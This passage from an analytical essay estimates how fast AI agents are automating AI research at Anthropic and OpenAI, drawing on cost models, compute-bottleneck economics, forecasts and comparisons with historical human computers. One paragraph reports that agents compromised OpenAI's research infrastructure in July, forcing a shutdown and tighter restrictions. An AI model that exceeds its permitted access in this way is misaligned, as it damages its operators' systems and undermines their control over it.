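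METR tried to find out whether this help was making Anthropic's models improve faster. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the question between August and October, examining test scores, computing power, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, progress that used to take a year takes just over six months. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

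Amdahl's law gives a way to compare this with Anthropic's own figure. Suppose that the 26 per cent of work Claude led took no human time at all and the rest took as long as before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

METR's 1.7 is higher, perhaps because Claude also speeds up work that people lead and may have led a larger share of the work by October. But METR's estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with a figure near 1.35. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, according to Lorica, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The comparison also assumes that models improve in proportion to the speed of the work, which may not hold if computing power limits progress.

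METR had no similar laboratory working without AI to compare Anthropic with, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions but little of the reasoning behind them. Globaia reports in a summary of the assessment that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

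Informed people can disagree about AI autonomy because the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the threshold.

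### The cost of an accepted result

Success rates alone don't show whether AI is cheaper. Someone has to pay for failed attempts and for the time people spend checking. If each attempt has the same chance of success, then

cost per accepted result = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

OpenAI's figures imply a price of roughly $53 an hour for an agent's time, which is the median researcher's $2,400 a day divided by 45.6 hours of running time. The hourly rate at list prices is probably higher, because the running time is an average raised by the heaviest users, while the $2,400 is a median, which they barely affect. OpenAI's own costs may be lower than its list prices.

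Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours at $200 an hour, or $400,000 a year, so the task costs $600. An agent takes two hours per attempt at $50 an hour. The researcher's pay and the agent's time per attempt are illustrative. The table applies OpenAI's October success rates to this example, although the rates for monitoring and serving code may come from tasks of other lengths.

| Kind of work | Success rate | Cost with 30 minutes of checking | Cost with 1 hour of checking | Cost with 2 hours of checking |
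|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | $250 | $380 | $630 |
| All tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 46% | $430 | $650 | $1,090 |
| Code to serve models | 25% | $800 | $1,200 | $2,000 |

An agent is therefore cheaper at monitoring runs unless checking its work takes nearly two hours. The limit is 53 minutes for the average task and only 15 minutes for serving code. That is too little time for most engineers to approve software that many customers depend on.

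In practice, a researcher may do the task personally after the agent fails once. This changes the average cost but not the break-even point. In both cases, delegating pays when

cost of one attempt + cost of checking < success rate × cost of a person doing the task

Even if the agent's time were free, each limit on checking time would rise by only half an hour. Set-up costs limited the effect of cheaper multiplication in the same way. Doubling researchers' pay would add only 15 minutes, because researchers also do the checking. A higher success rate or an easier way to check would move more work to agents.

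Agents can also monitor a training run all night, much as Langley's relay computer worked through problems after the staff had gone home. This saves more than three hours' pay when someone would otherwise have to stay awake, and people can often confirm the alerts quickly.

The formula leaves out mistakes that nobody notices in time. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Readers could check these arguments on paper, but a mistake in a training method might show up only after an expensive run.

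Agents can also do damage while they work. OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one form of training on its newest models for two weeks. A full account would average the losses from such interruptions over all the work agents do, but OpenAI doesn't estimate those losses in its September account.

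We can't calculate a cost per accepted result for open-ended research from these tests, because Kirgis and colleagues found no accepted results in two attempts. An agent's idea could still be worth having if a researcher can judge it quickly, but the cost must then include the researcher's time.

The NanoGPT speedrun is easier to price because its goal is a single number. Opus 4.8's run cost up to $10,000 and produced a 1.5 per cent gain, of which the maintainer would have accepted about 60 per cent, or 0.9 per cent. People's work costs $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain, so they would have achieved the same 0.9 per cent for about $2,250. METR thinks its agents ran experiments inefficiently, so a better setup could cost much less.

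Based on these combined estimates, AI is probably already cheaper than people for monitoring runs and for delegated coding tasks that are quick to check. It is probably still more expensive for code that needs a long review, and nobody has shown that it is cheaper for choosing questions or interpreting unexpected results. AI's advantage is much more uneven than ENIAC's, which was so large for long calculations that no plausible estimation error could reverse it.

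### The size of the research staff

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list price, more than the $1,600 a day that a researcher costs at $200 an hour. United Aircraft's spending was similarly divided in the 1950s, when it spent about as much on computer rent as on pay for the people who served the computers. To justify the list price, a researcher would have to get 2.5 times as much done with AI as without it. If OpenAI's real cost were a third of the list price, the researcher would have to get 1.5 times as much done.

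In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff for the November account, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team for three months' access to the best agents. On this rough estimate, six people with agents would do the work of a team of ten, so each would be about 1.7 times as productive. At $1,600 a day each, the four lost colleagues would have cost $6,400 a day, or about $1,070 for each person who stayed. This is less than half the list price of the AI that the median researcher uses. The two amounts would match if a researcher cost $900,000 a year, which is possible at a company that competes for very scarce staff.

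The respondents were answering a hypothetical question and did not have to name the colleagues who would leave. Three months is also too short to show what a team loses when it has fewer people to check results or train newcomers. The survey is stronger evidence that researchers value agents highly than that OpenAI could dismiss 40 per cent of its staff.

A count of research staff would be the closest equivalent to the number of people in a computing room. OpenAI's September account gives many figures per researcher but not the number of researchers. It also uses "researcher" for everyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. A count of all these people could stay level even if their work changed completely, just as the job title "computer" outlasted the original work at Langley.

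Even an accurate count could mislead, because agents may increase the amount of research that companies want to do. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. Cheaper coding may have led the company to want more experiments, but it also had much more computing power than in 2025. Measuring how much work agents have taken over would require knowing both the number of people and the hours they spend on each kind of task.

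Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failed experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents became good at solving such problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Its members now spend the time on other improvements to the company's systems.

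## Models and forecasts: how far the history applies to AI researchers

In late 2026, people at AI companies still chose most of the research questions and judged the answers, while AI agents did a growing share of the work in between. Some forecasters expect AI to be able to take over the whole job in 2027. Others think limited computing power, the difficulty of open-ended research or slow organizational change will hold it back.

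### The forecast for 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term refers roughly to AI so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

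This is a forecast of when a replacement lag begins, not when it ends. A company that prefers AI alone to people alone may still get better results from using both. If forced to choose in 1958, Langley might well have kept an IBM 704 and given up its human computers, but it still needed people to read film.

The group's main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implies that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Less than three months before, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues therefore compared several methods:

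| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of higher test scores on research speed | July or December 2027 |
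| Use only the runs of the group's model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. Several rely on the same few measurements from Anthropic, so an error in METR's estimate would shift several dates at once. The first three methods also leave out further acceleration from automation, which would bring the dates forward. On the other hand, employees may overestimate how much AI helps them.

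The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved one member's date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and admitted that nobody knew what time horizon such an AI would need. All three revisions in 2026 moved the dates earlier, so the previous forecasts were probably too late, but a group that moves its dates this much in response to one new report could easily have to move them again.

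Other people drew different conclusions from METR's assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects it by 2030, but also describes many sceptics. One of them, Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR measured progress in automating AI research, while an AI that beats experts in every field may need data that is hard to collect in other fields. This argument is a good reason to doubt the most dramatic forecasts, but it has little bearing on when AI could replace AI researchers.

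### The argument from slow companies

One argument for a large speed-up is a thought experiment about three companies with the same total computing power. The normal company resembles a leading AI company. The slow company has a fifth as many researchers, none better than average, and a fiftieth of the time to do its work. The automated company has 50 times as many researchers as the normal one, all world-class and working 50 times as fast.

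The slow company would presumably achieve much less than the normal one. Suppose the normal company could match the slow company's results in a tenth of the time. The step from the normal company to the automated one improves labour at least as much as the step from the slow company to the normal one, so the automated company should also make progress at least ten times as fast as the normal one, and perhaps 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why more labour would stop helping just beyond the level that companies happen to have today.

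The thought experiment's weak point is its comparison with the slow company. AI companies developed their methods around the amounts of labour and computing power they had. A company that suddenly lost most of its labour would do badly partly because those methods no longer suited it, whereas one that had always had so little labour would have found better ways to use its computers. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the value of labour. The automated company would also have to adapt at first, by working out how to use so many researchers, just as factory owners had to redesign their buildings before they gained much from electric motors. All the multiples are guesses, so the thought experiment is more useful for exposing assumptions than for estimating a speed-up.

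### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

AI researchers test their ideas by training and running models, which takes many expensive chips. More researchers, human or artificial, may add little if there aren't enough chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can make up for a shortage of computing power.

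They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, companies use about σ per cent more computing power per employee. When σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for limited computing power. When it is below 1, progress has a limit unless both labour and computing power increase.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their first model, which uses raw computing power, σ was 2.58. In their second, which uses the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest AI models, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make extra labour almost useless without more experiments. The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, but AI models grew so fast that a nearly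 full-size experiment became more expensive.

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this effectively holds the number of nearly full-size experiments constant, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also less secure, because σ fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated computing prices differently.

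Tom Davidson had answered an earlier version of the bottleneck argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He used a standard economic formula in which labour and computing power have equal weight. If computing power stays fixed and labour grows to L times today's amount, then

speed of progress = (½ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is below 1, the term with L shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves

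maximum speed = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Maximum speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 times today's | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 |

Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would limit progress to about six times today's speed. Davidson objects that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

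A sceptic could answer that only nearly full-size experiments matter. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the previous decade even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, but weaker evidence against one of 0.7, because growth in the number of researchers could have made up for the loss of experiments. Davidson thought the elasticity most likely lay between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of computing power would do little to slow the early stages of a speed-up but might stop it later.

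METR's estimate provides a rough test. In the formula, a 1.7-fold speed-up from labour alone is possible only if σ is above 0.43. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) likewise concludes that the recent acceleration rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because labour increased faster than before and computing power did not. But if the true speed-up were 1.1-fold, at the low end of the estimates, σ could be as low as about 0.1.

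Tadepalli disputes the premise: METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a major cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments probably contributed. If so, labour explains less of the acceleration and the test is weaker. Figures on how companies divide their chips could show who is right, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing these figures as one of three regular measurements.

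Even people who expect fast progress disagree about how much additional labour would speed it up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that employees would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall speed of progress, and takes Anthropic's own estimate to be about 40 times. If faster work counts the same as more staff, the first figure implies that progress could reach at most about seven times its current speed, and the second only about twice.

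### From a share of the work to a speed-up

A company's overall speed also depends on how much of its work AI can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can perform. If the tasks must always stay in fixed proportions, automating a share s of the work can raise output at most 1 ÷ (1 − s) times, the same limit as in Amdahl's law. If more of one task can partly make up for less of another, the limit is higher:

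maximum output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well tasks can replace each other. For example, a laboratory might replace one carefully chosen experiment with ten cheap ones. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61. The table applies both formulas to 26 per cent, the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led in August, and to two larger shares. The middle column assumes that checking takes up a fifth of the time people save.

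| Share of work automated | Fixed proportions, no checking | Fixed proportions, with checking | Tadepalli's limit, no checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 1.26 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 | 370 |

METR's figure of 1.7 is above what 26 per cent automation would allow with fixed proportions but below Tadepalli's limit, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. But the last column assumes unlimited AI labour, so the real gain at 90 per cent automation would be far less than 370-fold. Checking makes little difference at 26 per cent automation, but at 90 per cent it removes almost two thirds of the gain.

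The 80 per cent figure in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covers only coding, which is one part of a researcher's job. If writing code took up 30 per cent of researchers' time, for example, automating 80 per cent of it would remove 24 per cent of their work and make them about 1.3 times as fast.

Tadepalli also estimates, from the lengths of METR's tasks, that each doubling of AI's time horizon should automate about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. In Anthropic's records, Claude's share rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. With Tadepalli's doubling time of 131 days, the model would have predicted about 72 per cent by August.

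Some of the gap is probably because METR's tasks have clearer instructions than Anthropic's everyday work. But some of it may be a delay between AI becoming able to do a task and employees handing it over. If this delay explained the whole gap, Anthropic would have been about four and a half months behind what its models could do, which is very short compared with the delays in the case histories.

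Tadepalli mainly asks whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed number of chips and people. This requires fast enough growth in both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour each chip supplies. On recent data, the share of tasks is growing at more than three times the required rate, but labour per chip is growing only 7 per cent faster than required. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs. Tadepalli warns that this isn't a probability, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from past rather than current AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, similarly concludes that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out beforehand. If labour per chip grows only slowly, AI labour will stay scarce and companies will have more reason to keep paying people.

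### The case for slower change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly. But they think how quickly people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI might design drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They don't treat such obstacles as permanent, and they want researchers to work on making drug testing faster.

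They also take the automation of AI research seriously, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They plan to test agents regularly on long, messy research projects, because expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers in the first round.

This view and the AI Futures Project's forecast conflict less than they seem to. Lifland and colleagues predict when AI could do the research at a company that wants to use it. Kapoor and colleagues mostly describe the rest of society, where a company may have to change laws, professions and other people's habits. On AI researchers, they disagree about whether rapid progress on checkable tasks will carry over to choosing questions and interpreting surprising results. Repeated open-ended tests would be better evidence on this than further increases in time horizon.

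### Comparing AI researchers with human computers

These forecasts use recent data on AI, not the history of earlier occupations. The comparison below is therefore an inference from the case histories, and some parts have much better evidence than others.

**Set-up costs.** Human computers kept small jobs because programming a machine to do those jobs cost more than doing them by hand. AI agents can write their own programs from instructions in ordinary language, which should considerably shorten the lag before machines take over such work. At Los Alamos, hand computing ended within a few years of the introduction of a system that cut programming time by a factor of about 20. At OpenAI, agents went within a few months from working fewer hours than the researchers to working several times as many.

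Explaining a task to an agent still takes time. In the earlier example, a three-hour task costs $600 if a researcher does it. Delegating it to an agent that succeeds 46 per cent of the time saves $76 on average, if the agent's time and the checking cost $100 each. At the researcher's rate of $200 an hour, 23 minutes spent explaining the task would cancel the saving. Better models would help by succeeding more often and needing less explanation.

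**Checking.** The time people need to check AI's work lengthens the lag, a problem companies already report. Anthropic says its engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and The Next Web reports that human review of this code has become the constraint. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so employees have built tools to monitor the agents instead.

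People checked human computers' tables by taking differences between successive entries, a mechanical test that junior staff could carry out. No test that simple exists for a research conclusion. This obstacle to automating research could shrink quickly if AI became reliable enough to check other AI's work, but a company would first have to establish that the checker didn't make the same mistakes as the AI researcher.

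**Computing power.** Limited computing power restricts how much AI agents can do, but it also makes good judgement more valuable. An experiment that uses 1,000 chips for a day at $2 an hour each costs $48,000, or 30 times the $1,600 that a researcher costs for the day. A researcher who made such an experiment 4 per cent more useful would be worth keeping. This protects researchers' jobs only while they choose experiments better than AI does. After that, a company short of chips has a strong reason to spend their salaries on more computing power. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results leave the size of both effects uncertain.

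**Making and using the machine.** Most organizations that employed human computers had to wait for a manufacturer to supply the machine. In Weinberg's offices, delivery alone took about 15 months. An AI company can use a new model before releasing it, train it for the company's own work and use it to help build the next one. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. This is good evidence that companies that make AI adopt it quickly, but it is not good evidence that they soon stop needing people.

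AT&T made its own switches too and still took decades to replace its local operators, but it had to change its customers' equipment and habits. An AI company can change its research methods without asking its customers to do anything, so AT&T's experience is probably a better guide to how slowly AI will spread through the rest of the economy than to how slowly AI research will be automated.

**Open-ended work.** The biggest difference between the two occupations is that AI researchers plan their own procedures, and this lengthens the lag. In this they are more like Prony's algebraicists than the people who did his arithmetic. Stored-program computers took over the arithmetic but increased the need for people who could plan it. So we can learn from the disappearance of human computers how an organization replaces people who follow rules, but little about how it would replace the people who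 write them.

Unlike earlier machines, AI can already do some of the planning, though how much is disputed. In a typical run of the AI Futures Project's model that matches METR's estimate, AI's research judgement had reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026. But this is the level the model needs to explain the acceleration, not a direct measurement. The two rejected projects in the test by Kirgis and colleagues can't settle the question either, because they involved older models. Moving up to planning has been the usual way out for people whose tasks machines took over. If AI learns to plan research well, that option would disappear too.

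**Demand for research.** Cheaper research may lead companies to do more of it, which can preserve jobs for a time. If AI cuts the human work per experiment to a fifth and a company runs five times as many experiments, it needs the same number of people. But if a shortage of chips limits the company to twice as many experiments, it needs only 40 per cent as many people. A shortage of computing power could therefore both slow AI progress and reduce research jobs.

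The Los Alamos case suggests that growing demand for research may not protect researchers, because machines and programmers did the extra calculation there. More research would protect researchers only if each additional project still needed something from them.

**Hiring and departures.** Companies may also reduce their staff slowly by not replacing people who leave. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. The offices Weinberg studied in the 1950s also laid off hardly anyone. Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, according to Wilmers and colleagues, and its managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy. If a company stopped hiring researchers and 15 per cent left each year, half would still be there after just over four years, even if AI could do all their work. The companies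 interviewed were Anthropic's customers in many industries, so they are only a rough guide to what an AI company would do.

Rules can keep people at work after a machine becomes cheaper. The Mathematical Tables Project had its workers calculate with pencils largely because its sponsor wanted to create jobs. The rules proposed for AI research are about safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

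Such a wait would lengthen the lag by months, not years. If a company produced a much stronger model every 180 days, a 90-day wait would stretch the interval to at most 270 days, or 1.5 times as long. The company could shorten that interval by continuing its research with the older model. The rule would matter more if AI accelerated progress, because an interval of 60 days would grow to as much as 150, or 2.5 times as long. Lifland and colleagues want much stronger measures, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Those could postpone the date when AI can replace researchers, whereas a rule on how companies use finished models would mainly affect what happens afterward.
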